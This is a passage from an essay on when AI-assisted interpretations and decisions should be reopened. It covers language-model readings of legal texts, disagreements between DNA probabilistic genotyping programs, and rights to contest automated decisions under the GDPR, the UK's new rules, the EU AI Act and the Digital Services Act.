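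A study by Martínez, which they summarise, used real American cases and found that GPT-4 matched laypeople in 83% of those where laypeople had a clear majority view. Martínez concluded that a model can track that view at least as well as a court. Purushothama and colleagues concluded that a tool that is wrong about one time in six defeats its purpose. The results are compatible, and the dispute is over whether to compare the model with a perfect reader or with a judge. When a model's output challenges a judge's conclusion, the comparison with a judge is more relevant, because the judge may also have misjudged what ordinary people mean. But neither side can tell from the average who is right about "landscaping".

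### Contracts with a missing term

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that experiments cannot validate such methods because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, responded by creating one. They hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked people and language models to predict it from the rest of the contract and a scenario in which the term would matter. Laypeople were right about half the time, practising lawyers 59% of the time and the models 88%. The models also did well on more than 100 other contracts.

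This is good evidence that a contract contains more information about a missing term than lawyers assumed, but weaker evidence about disputed words. The parties had agreed on every hidden term and written it down, whereas parties go to court over points they never considered or never agreed on. Arbel and Hoffman exclude terms on which the parties deliberately disagreed. They suggest that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence that the other side can contest, but a court would still need some way to test it.

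### What a likelihood ratio means

Interpreting DNA with software raises a similar problem, but the output is a number. A laboratory examines a sample at about 20 places, called loci, where people's DNA varies, and produces a chart of peaks. Taller peaks generally mean more DNA. A very low peak may be real or an artefact of the process, so laboratories usually ignore peaks below a set height, called the analytical threshold. If the sample is a mixture, the software then works out which combinations of people could have produced the remaining peaks.

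As *When algorithms testify* explains, the software compares the probability of observing this DNA profile under two hypotheses:

likelihood ratio = P(profile | the suspect contributed) / P(profile | someone else contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means the profile is 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as if the suspect did not. A ratio of 1/1,000 means the reverse, and a ratio of 1 means the profile is equally probable either way, so it doesn't help show whether the suspect contributed.

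The probability that the suspect contributed depends on the other evidence as well as the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds from the other evidence by the ratio gives the updated odds. Suppose the other evidence makes it ten times as likely as not that a suspect handled a bag. A ratio of 1/24 favours the suspect, but it only lowers the odds to 10/24, a probability of about 29%. A ratio of 1 in 1.2 million lowers them to 1 in 120,000, which leaves almost no doubt that the suspect did not handle the bag.

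### STRmix and TrueAllele

Two widely used programs, STRmix and TrueAllele, produced very different likelihood ratios for the same item of evidence, a plastic bag in a California drug case. *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) reports that STRmix calculated the DNA results to be 24 times more probable if the defendant had not contributed to the mixture than if the defendant had. TrueAllele's figure, also in favour of non-contribution, was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, compared the results locus by locus and attributed the gap to modelling parameters, different analytical thresholds, different estimates of each person's share of the DNA, and a special procedure by which TrueAllele assigns ratios at some loci.

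The developers of both programs replied that the threshold explained most of the difference. Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024), in a commentary on Thompson's article, say that TrueAllele used 210 peaks, while STRmix, with the laboratory's threshold of 40 units of peak height, used 24. (Perlin works for Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele.) They reran STRmix at ten thresholds, and the table includes the results they report, all expressed as factors in favour of the defendant.

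| Program and threshold | Peaks used | Factor against contribution |
|---|---|---|
| TrueAllele, as reported | 210 | 1.2 million |
| STRmix at 40, as reported | 24 | 24 |
| STRmix at 90 | 11 | 3.35 |
| STRmix at 20 | 38 | 30.5 million |
| STRmix at 10 | 54 | 4.8 million |

Perlin and colleagues conclude that more data yields more information, but the results don't rise steadily. Lowering the threshold from 20 to 10 added 16 peaks but reduced the factor to less than a sixth of its previous value. The table doesn't show which threshold is best.

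The STRmix developers ran their own check in *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (2023). At a threshold of 25, STRmix gave a factor of about 125,000, compared with about 1.7 million for TrueAllele. This narrowed the gap from at least 50,000-fold to about 13-fold. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* reports that STRmix and another program, EuroForMix, generally differ by less than a factor of ten on mixtures. With similar inputs, STRmix and TrueAllele therefore differed by only a little more than is usual between programs.

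An analyst also tells STRmix how many people's DNA to assume is in the mixture, as a US court opinion on FindLaw describes, and the program relies on that number. In the California case the analyst assumed two. When the STRmix developers assumed three, with the threshold still at 25, the factor fell from 125,000 to 20. They saw no sign of a third person in the data, so they consider two far more plausible. With a built-in function that allows for both possibilities, the factor was about 17,000.

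#### Whether to rerun the software

Thompson recommends repeating such analyses with different thresholds and reporting any large differences. The STRmix developers strongly object. A lower threshold may add real DNA or artefacts, and the analyst cannot tell which from the likelihood ratio. Of the 11 extra peaks between 25 and 40, four matched the defendant and seven did not. The analyst would have several ratios and no basis for choosing among them. They might be tempted to pick the most convenient one, which the developers call "LR shopping".

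They are right that a rerun cannot establish the correct ratio. But it can show how much a ratio depends on a setting that another laboratory might have chosen differently, which helps in deciding whether to reopen a conclusion. Changing the conclusion requires evidence about which setting is more accurate, and both sides agree that this evidence comes from samples a laboratory has mixed from known contributors. To prevent shopping for a favorable ratio, the laboratory should choose the alternative settings before anyone sees a result and report every ratio.

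In the California case, the prosecutor dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, and there was no trial. Cybergenetics (2023) maintains that "both programs were right", given their different methods and data. This claim is defensible if the question is whether the evidence favoured the defendant, since it did in every run that either group of developers describes. It is less satisfactory for a jury that has to decide how much weight to give the result.

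A disagreement about which way the evidence points would be more serious. The STRmix developers report that in *New York v. Hillary* their program gave a ratio of about 300,000 in favour of the suspect having contributed to a sample. They quote an email in which Perlin says TrueAllele found no statistical support for a match. They had not seen the TrueAllele results, but suggest that a lower threshold may again have caused the difference.

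### Tests for cases without an answer key

These disputes suggest testing the AI system's reading before reopening a conclusion that no outcome will confirm or refute. A reviewer can run the system again with the same input, then with a reworded question or another defensible setting, and then try a different model. If the reading changes, the original output is a poor reason to reopen the conclusion. If a number changes but its direction does not, as in the California case, the reviewer needs to know whether the size of the number affects the decision.

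The next step is to compare the disagreement with how qualified people divide on the same question. Who is qualified depends on the question. Ordinary speakers can say what "landscaping" means in everyday English, but the legal effect of a clause is a question for lawyers. If nearly all qualified people agree with the adopted conclusion, a model that differs is more likely to have misread the text. If most of them agree with the model, the conclusion should be reconsidered. An even split is also a reason to reopen a conclusion that treated the text as clear.

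For DNA ratios, a reviewer can ask whether the gap is larger than the gaps laboratories or programs usually produce on similar mixtures. A 50,000-fold gap is larger than usual.

Finally, a reviewer can ask each side to name the assumption that divides them. In the DNA case it was mainly the threshold, which a laboratory can investigate. In other cases the assumption will be about method. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on professional judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy for a party did not, whereas sympathy did influence the judges. Prompting GPT-4o to behave more like a judge made no difference. If a judge and a model disagree for that reason, running the model again will not settle the disagreement, and the reviewer has to decide whether the law allows sympathy to count.

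A reason that someone can check may be enough to reopen a conclusion even if the AI output fails the other tests. If a model's output includes a definition on page 40 that the judge overlooked, the definition matters no matter how unstable the model's answers are. Waldon and colleagues recommend using models in much this way, to find arguments a judge has missed rather than to get a verdict.

### A bathtub full of paint

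In one of the test disputes in *Prompting from the bench*, a home insurance policy covers damage from a "sudden, unforeseen flow of water from an internal source", and gives burst pipes and faulty appliances as examples. Belinda, a sculptor, fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint runs through the floor and damages the walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of respondents thought she was covered.

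Suppose the insurer refuses the claim and Belinda's lawyer submits GPT-4's answer. The first thing to check is the prompt, which included an instruction to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub is plainly an internal source, and the doubtful word is "water", which the prompt did not highlight. The survey respondents apparently saw the policy and the story without that instruction, so they may not have answered quite the same question as GPT-4.

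The insurer and the lawyer now agree on a set of wordings before anyone runs them. They run each wording ten times on each of three models from different companies. The table gives invented results, showing how many times out of ten each model concluded that Belinda was covered.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Belinda covered? | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Is Belinda not covered? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
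| Considering how people understand "internal source", is she covered? | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Considering how people understand "water", is she covered? | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The lawyer's answer stays the same across reruns and with a different model, but it changes when the question is reworded. Someone who tested only the third question would have thought the answer reliable. The output therefore doesn't justify reopening the refusal.

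If the answers to all four questions had favoured coverage, the insurer would have had to look at how people answered. At the survey's average of 30 people per dispute, 17% is about five people. Even with such a small sample, most ordinary speakers probably side with the insurer, and their view counts for more in deciding ordinary meaning than a model's prediction of it. If respondents had split evenly, the insurer should have reopened the claim, because it would have treated an ambiguous term as clear. Courts often resolve such ambiguity against the insurer that drafted the policy.

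The lawyer may still have a better argument. Suppose the lawyer explains that the claim assumes "water" in this policy means any liquid that escapes from household plumbing. The insurer can check that assumption against the rest of the policy. If an exclusion elsewhere refers to "water, including other liquids in baths or tanks", that would be a good reason to reopen the refusal, whether or not the lawyer had consulted a model. The review could still confirm the refusal, for example if that wording applies only to the exclusion.

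### When a stable reading is wrong

One objection to the stability test is that a wrong reading can pass it. Purushothama and colleagues found that three of the models they tested gave the same answer to the basic question in all 138 disputes, and they compare such models to a stopped clock. Repeating that question would never have revealed the problem.

The remedy is to change something that ought to matter. A model that denied coverage should grant it when told that Belinda's bathtub contained water. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contract terms to favour the other side, the models' predictions changed accordingly. A useful reading should change with the relevant facts but not with the wording of the question. Passing this test doesn't prove that a reading is correct, but it rules out a model that ignores the case.

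Shared bias is harder to detect. If several models have learned from similar text, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent judges. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Where the marking rules did not cover a point, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. For example, they disagreed on whether an answer that omits a decisive citation should lose marks within its grade band or drop to a lower band. Twenty-two of the 26 models graded in or near the majority's range. Only one model came close to the minority reading, and it did so inconsistently.

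The lone examiner was outvoted but not necessarily wrong, because the models may share a tendency to read such rules one way, and the rules themselves don't settle the point. The researchers add that choosing a model because it agrees with most examiners would build the majority's reading into later grading.

Arbel and Hoffman's results suggest that models also share a bias toward usual terms. Their models were nearly always right when the hidden term was commercially normal, but only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Differently trained models also tended to give the same answer, so on unusual contracts they were probably often wrong together. A party who negotiated an unusual term should be wary of an argument that five models all predicted the usual one. In *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text*, Curl, Henderson and colleagues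 (2025) also raise the concern that private interests shape the models. Using models from different companies gives some protection against one company's influence, but not against influences the companies share.

People trained in the same profession can share biases too, so adding lawyers is not a complete answer. It is better to have somebody state the minority reading in full and have the reviewer answer its reasons, however few readers support it. In the Thai example, the Bar Council could then decide how many marks to deduct for a missing citation and write that into the marking rules.

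## Challenges by the person affected

Belinda's lawyer could argue about the word "water" because Belinda had the policy and knew why the insurer had refused her claim. Most people who want to challenge an AI-assisted interpretation have less information. They may not know that software was involved, which data it used or whether anyone checked its output. European law gives some of them a right to an explanation and to human review, but mostly for fully automated decisions.

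### Who has to show what

Huang and Grote divide the burden of proof between developers and institutions, who have to show that a model is reliable across the whole population, and the person contesting a single decision, who has to find what went wrong in it. That person is usually a layperson, while the institution holds the data and may prefer that nobody finds the error, since admitting a mistake can reduce trust in it or lead to liability. This imbalance is a good reason to keep the triggering standard low, because claimants who had to prove the mistake before anyone reopened the file could succeed only if they already had the file.

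On paper, EU law requires even less than a serious possibility of error. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people affected by certain automated decisions obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, and it doesn't require them to present evidence. Under Article 12, an organisation can refuse a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", but it has to demonstrate this.

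Article 22 doesn't specify how thorough the review of a challenge must be or when the reviewer has to change the result. A sensible arrangement is for the challenger to point to something a reviewer can check, such as a payment the institution has misunderstood, and for the institution to justify its conclusion from its own records, because only the institution can say what the software's output was and what its staff did with it.

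### GDPR Article 22 and the Court's rulings

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The regulation's examples are recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

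An organisation may take such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The safeguards in Article 22(3) apply when the decision is based on a contract or consent. If a law authorises the decision, that law must include its own safeguards, which matters for public benefits. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

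The Court of Justice of the EU extended Article 22 in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused the applicant a loan. SCHUFA argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have had no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which could, would not have counted as making a decision.

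Under the ruling, Article 22 can still apply when a human signs off on the decision. But "draws strongly" is hard to measure. A caseworker who follows a score in 98% of cases may be deferring to it, or may have checked each case and found the score was usually right.

In February 2025 the Court considered what the person is entitled to know, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that organisations must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand how the organisation used the data. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be enough, but handing over a formula isn't. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to give the information to a regulator or court,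 which decides what to disclose. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

The duty to explain the logic of a decision applies to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. An organisation that maintains a person made the decision can therefore decline to give the explanation that might show how little that person did. The challenger can still request a copy of their personal data, which should include any score about them, but may need a regulator to find out how staff used the score.

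According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, 171 French Uber drivers complained through a human rights organisation. Uber's system had automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The Dutch regulator found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber hadn't adequately informed drivers about them. Uber has appealed. It called the fine "disproportionate" and said that people now take part in such decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Biçer, 2026, *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions*).

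The text of the GDPR may change. Data protection authorities have read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, and Rijo notes that the European Commission has tried to change that reading. In October 2026 the member states agreed their negotiating position on a wider set of amendments. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that talks with the European Parliament will start once Parliament has its own position. The member states also want to simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests. Depending on the final wording, that could make it easier to refuse a challenge.

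### Articles 22A to 22D in the UK

The UK replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, notes that the new articles are not retroactive. Organisations can now make significant decisions solely by automated means on more legal grounds than in the EU, including their own legitimate interests. But they must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to health data and other sensitive categories.

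The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition "to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). A right of challenge protects only people who use it, so a driver in Britain whom software wrongly suspends may have to object first, whereas a driver in France can rely on a prohibition without doing anything, at least as regulators read Article 22. The law firm Mills & Reeve nevertheless warns in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that Uber's process might still have been unlawful in the UK, because the safeguards are compulsory.

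### Meaningful human involvement

Both the EU and UK rules depend on whether a person took a meaningful part in the decision. European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that a token review doesn't count. The ICO's draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (31 March 2026) defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement.

The ICO set out more detailed expectations in an October 2026 call for evidence on AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO recommends that reviewers have the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. They should also weigh the factors the system relied on. Where an agent makes a chain of decisions, human input at one point does not necessarily amount to meaningful involvement in the whole process.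 For example, if an agent rejects 200 of 250 housing applications and an official carefully chooses among the other 50, no person has considered the 200 rejected applications.

These expectations are still draft guidance. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that the ICO had planned to finalise the March draft in the summer. It also reports that a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is unlikely to take effect before 2027. On 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

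The German radiologists in the PRAIM study would easily meet the ICO's expectations, because they were trained to read the images and could reject an alert, which they often did. Many other cases are less clear. A reviewer may formally have full authority but also a target of 150 files a day, which leaves about three minutes for each. The viewing log is better evidence than the job description, since it shows which documents the reviewer opened and for how long. Because the organisation holds that log, it should have to show that the involvement was meaningful, and having no record should count against it.

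### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act covers some decisions in which a person took part. It treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, decisions on public benefits, law enforcement and the administration of justice. The second is AI that is part of a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift.

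Article 86 gives a right to an explanation to people affected by a decision based on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies even if a human made the final decision. It doesn't include a right to a review, so anyone who wants one needs another legal basis. Article 86 also doesn't cover Annex I products, which include medical devices such as mammography software, so a woman cannot use it to find out whether a radiologist rejected an alert about her.

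Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can oversee and override high-risk systems, may even narrow the right to contest. It encourages organisations to involve a person in each decision, and the more meaningful that involvement is, the less likely the decision is to fall under GDPR Article 22. The person affected may then lose the right to demand review by a second person.

The 2026 amendments delayed much of this. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 14, will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A separate rule applies to public authorities.

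Article 86 is in Chapter IX, outside the sections that were postponed, so on that reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the act's general starting date. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which was postponed. An agency could therefore argue that it owes nobody an explanation until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a claimant should still ask for the explanation and also cite the GDPR.

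### California's rules for businesses

California's privacy regulator sets a similar boundary in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. The rules do not apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions are close to the ICO's description of a meaningful reviewer. Rijo gives 1 January 2027 as the date the rules' main duties begin.

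A business that uses such technology for a significant decision, for example about a job or a loan, generally has to let people opt out. In many cases it can instead let them appeal to a human reviewer, who must consider what they submit and can overturn the decision. The rules apply only to businesses, so they wouldn't help someone whose dispute is with a state benefits office.

### A benefits case

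In a hypothetical case, Marta receives housing benefit. A risk model compares her declared income with her bank data, finds deposits of €300 a month that she hasn't declared, and gives her file a score of 0.87 for undeclared income. The agency stops her benefit. The deposits are actually repayments of a loan Marta made to her sister. The bank data are correct, but the agency has misinterpreted them.

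| How the agency decided | GDPR in the EU | GDPR in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Software stops the benefit at any score above 0.8. | Article 22 applies. If a national law authorises the process, that law must provide the safeguards. | Articles 22A to 22D apply, with a right to human intervention and to contest. |
| A caseworker confirms the score in ten seconds without opening the bank statements. | Probably the same, because the involvement is token. | Probably the same. |
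| A caseworker reads the statements, writes that the deposits look like wages and stops the benefit. | Probably outside Article 22, unless the caseworker drew strongly on the score. | Probably outside Articles 22A to 22D. |

Marta loses the same money for the same wrong reason in all three versions, but her data protection rights are weakest in the third. The caseworker in that version takes more care, which generally makes errors less likely. It doesn't help Marta, because the caseworker saw the score first and then found deposits that seemed to confirm it.

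She has other remedies. The GDPR lets her correct inaccurate data, but the deposits are recorded accurately. Article 86 may get her an explanation of the model's role. Her best option is probably the ordinary benefits appeal, which is available whether a person or a program made the decision. In Britain, for example, a claimant can usually ask the department to reconsider and then go to an independent tribunal. But the appeal may cover only the caseworker's note about wages. A tribunal that doesn't know about the score can't consider whether it influenced how the caseworker read the statements.

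To start a review, Marta should need only the record of her original transfer to her sister and a message that mentions repayment. Those documents raise a serious possibility of error. The reviewer then decides whether they are enough to restore the benefit, and may want to check that the repayments add up to the loan.

In breast screening, if two radiologists read a woman's mammogram, she has no right to contest the result under Article 22, even if one of them rejected a correct AI alert. If software alone reports the mammogram as normal, as Vara's newly certified system can, Article 22 arguably applies, along with its stricter conditions for health data. A screening service might reply that a normal result isn't a decision with significant effects, but a woman whose cancer was missed could argue that it was. A service can avoid this difference in rights by offering everyone the same review,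 even where the law doesn't require it.

### What a counterfactual explanation can and cannot do

A counterfactual explanation might tell Marta that she would have kept her benefit if the deposits had been below €100 a month. Such explanations are easy to produce, don't require anyone to inspect the model's inner workings, and make sense to laypeople. The Court's remark in the Dun & Bradstreet case suggests that a counterfactual explanation may sometimes satisfy the GDPR. Huang and Grote examine whether these explanations help someone who wants a past decision changed, and conclude that this depends on the kind of error.

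#### Discrimination

Counterfactuals are most useful for challenging discrimination. If an applicant learns that the model would have offered an interview to an otherwise identical white applicant, that may be enough to justify demanding a review. More often, a counterfactual is only one part of an argument. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, failed to get low-skilled service jobs after taking personality tests. The counterfactual in his case is that a better test score would have got him an interview. Behm would also have to show that his illness explained the score and that it didn't matter for the work. He had job reports that supported the second point. An applicant with the same counterfactual but no such reports would have a weaker case.

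Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because many are true of the same decision. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have been hired if he had one more year of experience, and also if he were white. Software that looks for the smallest change might report only the extra year of experience. This would help him with his next application but hide his grounds for contesting this rejection. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on either counterfactual.

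An institution that chooses which counterfactual to disclose can choose one that reveals no problem. It can also miss discrimination unintentionally. Given the same application, a model may reject a woman of colour, a white woman and a man of colour, but accept a white man. Testing for discrimination therefore requires changing characteristics in combination as well as one at a time. If each characteristic has one alternative, two characteristics require three tests and ten require 1,023.

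#### A pattern that doesn't fit the person

A model can be accurate in general and wrong about one person. For example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. The counterfactual is that his risk would not be high if he ate meat. For most people this reasoning is sound, because a vegan diet often contains less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, and people with this blood disorder tend to have too much iron. Even if the model is right 95% of the time, he has a good argument that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong.

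The counterfactual helped Yaojun by showing which pattern the model had applied to him, but to use it he had to know about iron, anaemia and thalassaemia. Huang and Grote consider that a lot to expect. Yaojun's disagreement with the model, like Dr Parker's with PE-TER, is over missing history, but here the patient has to identify what is missing.

#### Wrong data

Counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find plain data errors. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because her file contains the wrong debt-to-income ratio. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a ratio below a certain figure, she can see that hers is already lower and that something is wrong. If it tells her that a larger deposit would have been enough, she learns nothing about the error. Huang and Grote propose showing people the data on file, asking them to confirm it, and rerunning the decision if anything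 was wrong.

That remedy should come first in any review, because it takes little effort and doesn't require the challenger to guess. It would also have helped Marta, who could have explained the deposits if the agency had asked about them before it stopped her benefit.

#### Letting people ask their own questions

Huang and Grote propose letting people ask a model several counterfactual questions of their own. Behm could check his suspicion about the personality test and then another about race, without depending on what the employer chose to disclose. The number of questions has to be limited, because someone who asks enough of them may be able to reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. A case worker with legal and technical knowledge would help people decide what to ask, much as a physician asks a patient with headaches about habits the patient hadn't thought to mention.

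They acknowledge that case workers are expensive, that companies want to protect business secrets, and that people who learn how a model works can game it, which is easier for those who are already well off. They present their proposal as one example of the support people need, and caution against treating counterfactual explanations alone as a cheap solution.

If a person made the final decision, a counterfactual describes only the model's part in it. Marta might learn that deposits below €100 would have lowered her score to 0.3 but still not know whether the caseworker would have stopped her benefit at that score. She also needs the caseworker's reasons and the order in which the caseworker saw the evidence.

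### What challengers want

In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people who had rented out their homes how they would challenge a system designed for the city of Amsterdam. When someone reported an address, the system would estimate the probability that it was being rented illegally to tourists. The city had not used the system, so the interviewees had to imagine that it had flagged them.

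Participants in the study by Yurrita and colleagues wanted information that would help them understand and respond to the decision, and a chance to discuss it with officials or outside advisers. They also wanted support from the authority and from other people in the same position, and to know who was responsible for what. Yurrita and colleagues conclude that contesting a decision is cooperative work and cannot consist only of individual appeals.

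Huang and Grote, by contrast, describe the relationship between challenger and institution as adversarial. Both descriptions can be right at different stages. Marta and the agency share an interest in finding out what the deposits are. But if the agency has already accused her of fraud, or has to pay compensation for its mistake, she needs an adviser who doesn't work for it. The interviewees may also have been more cooperative than people facing a real accusation.

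People generally prefer a human reviewer to an algorithmic one. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that this is because people expect a human to be easier to influence, which would give them more control over the result. In its online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human reviewers. A reviewer's openness to influence is valuable if it means listening to Marta's account of the loan, but it is a weakness if articulate claimants win more often than others with equally good cases. The preference is a good reason to offer human review, but it doesn't show that humans review more accurately.

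### Four ways to organise a challenge

Laws that let people contest decisions differ in how precisely they set out the procedure and in whether they specify the grounds on which a challenger should win. Four existing laws cover the combinations.

| | Grounds left open | Grounds specified |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure left open | Right to contest automated decisions (GDPR) | Right to be forgotten (EU) |
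| Procedure laid down | Copyright notice and takedown (US) | Disputes over credit card bills (US) |

The GDPR gives people a right to contest a decision but does not specify detailed steps or grounds for doing so. This makes the right adaptable to decisions about loans, jobs or benefits, but it also leaves the organisation to design the review of its own decision. A person whose challenge fails has few standards for judging that review.

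Under the right to be forgotten, people can ask a search engine company to remove results about them that are inaccurate, irrelevant or excessive. The company has to weigh their privacy against the public's interest in the information, but it largely decides for itself how to handle requests.

Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a copyright owner can notify a platform of alleged infringement, and the platform removes the material to keep its protection from liability. If the uploader sends a counter-notice, the platform restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner goes to court. The procedure is fast and predictable, and it never requires the platform to work out who is right.

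The US Fair Credit Billing Act sets out both the grounds for disputing a charge and the steps that follow. It lists what counts as a billing error. If a cardholder reports one in writing within 60 days, the card company must acknowledge the report within 30 days and correct or explain the charge within 90. In the meantime, it can't try to collect the disputed amount.

The credit card model is the best starting point for a case like Marta's, mainly because of that last rule. If her benefit continued during the review, the agency would have a reason to finish quickly, and she could afford to wait. The agency would lose money on claimants who turned out to be wrong and couldn't repay the benefit. It could limit that loss by continuing payment only for people who raise a specific doubt it can check.

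Grounds for a challenge are harder to list for interpretations than for bills, where errors such as a wrong amount or a duplicate charge are easy to define in advance. A list of errors in benefit files might include outdated income and mistaken identity but leave out repayments from a sister. An agency should therefore include a general ground for evidence that its staff may have misunderstood.

### Appeals against content moderation

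Online platforms handle far more challenges than benefits agencies or hospitals. When a platform in the EU removes a post, the Digital Services Act requires it to tell the user why and whether it used automated means. Article 20 gives the user at least six months to complain free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and the platform may not decide complaints by automated means alone. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Small platforms are generally exempt.

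These rights apply whether a person or a classifier made the original decision. If a classifier flags a joke and a moderator mistakes it for a threat, the user can complain just as they could if software alone had removed the post. The Digital Services Act avoids the gap in the GDPR, and users don't have to find out how much a moderator did to know which rights apply.

A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to an independent settlement body under Article 21, usually for free or for a small fee. The body's decision doesn't bind the platform. The user can also go to court.

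Platforms have to publish how many complaints they receive and how often they reverse a decision. The reversal rate can be far from the error rate because users choose which decisions to challenge. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Users complain about 6% of the wrongful removals and 1% of the others. Reviewers restore 80% of the wrongly removed posts they see and 5% of the rest. The platform then reverses 525 of the 1,500 decisions users challenge, or 35%, although only 10% of its removals were wrong.

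| | Complaining is difficult | Complaining is easier |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about wrong removals | 600 | 1,200 |
| Complaints about correct removals | 900 | 4,500 |
| Wrongly removed posts restored | 480 | 960 |
| Correctly removed posts restored | 45 | 225 |
| Reversal rate | 35% | 21% |

In the first column, the platform reverses 35% of the decisions that users challenge, although only 10% of its removals were wrong. Another 9,400 wrongly removed posts are never reviewed. In the second column, the platform makes complaining easier, so that 12% of users with wrongly removed posts and 5% of the others complain. The reversal rate falls to 21%, but the platform restores twice as many wrongly removed posts. A regulator that judged the platform by its reversal rate alone might conclude that users needed the procedure less, even though it was helping more of them.

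Reversal rates at dispute settlement bodies are even harder to interpret. Those bodies see only users who persisted, often after losing an internal complaint. A platform may also concede weak cases or fail to send the disputed post. If the body then decides for the user, its decision doesn't show whether the removal was right. The rate for Article 21 disputes therefore can't be applied to removals in general, or to benefit decisions, where a claimant who gives up may lose money needed for rent.

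## Reopening cases already closed

Most rights to complain or appeal expire. In the US Social Security system, a claimant who doesn't appeal in time generally loses the right to further review, and the decision becomes binding, which lawyers call finality. According to the Social Security Administration's *When the Appeals Council or an Administrative Law Judge May Exercise the Discretion to Reopen*, officials may reopen a binding decision on certain grounds, but they don't have to.

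Reopening a closed case takes a stronger reason than revising a pending one, partly because people have relied on the result. A veteran who has received disability payments for years may have taken on a mortgage that depends on them. *Service connection*, a US federal regulation published online in the eCFR, protects this reliance. Once the government has accepted for ten years that a disability resulted from military service, it can withdraw that finding only for fraud or if military records clearly show that the person didn't qualify. Reliance can also be a reason to reopen a case, because a woman who relies on a mammogram wrongly read as normal may ignore a lump.

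Evidence also becomes harder to use as it ages. Subelack and colleagues had 242 archived mammograms of women with interval cancers, but their AI system could read only 119 because it was incompatible with some of the older machines. A radiologist who rereads a mammogram from 2019 also has less time for this week's, and the woman has probably had several newer ones since. An old case therefore often has a higher c and a lower L in the cost rule above.

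### Grounds for reopening in US law

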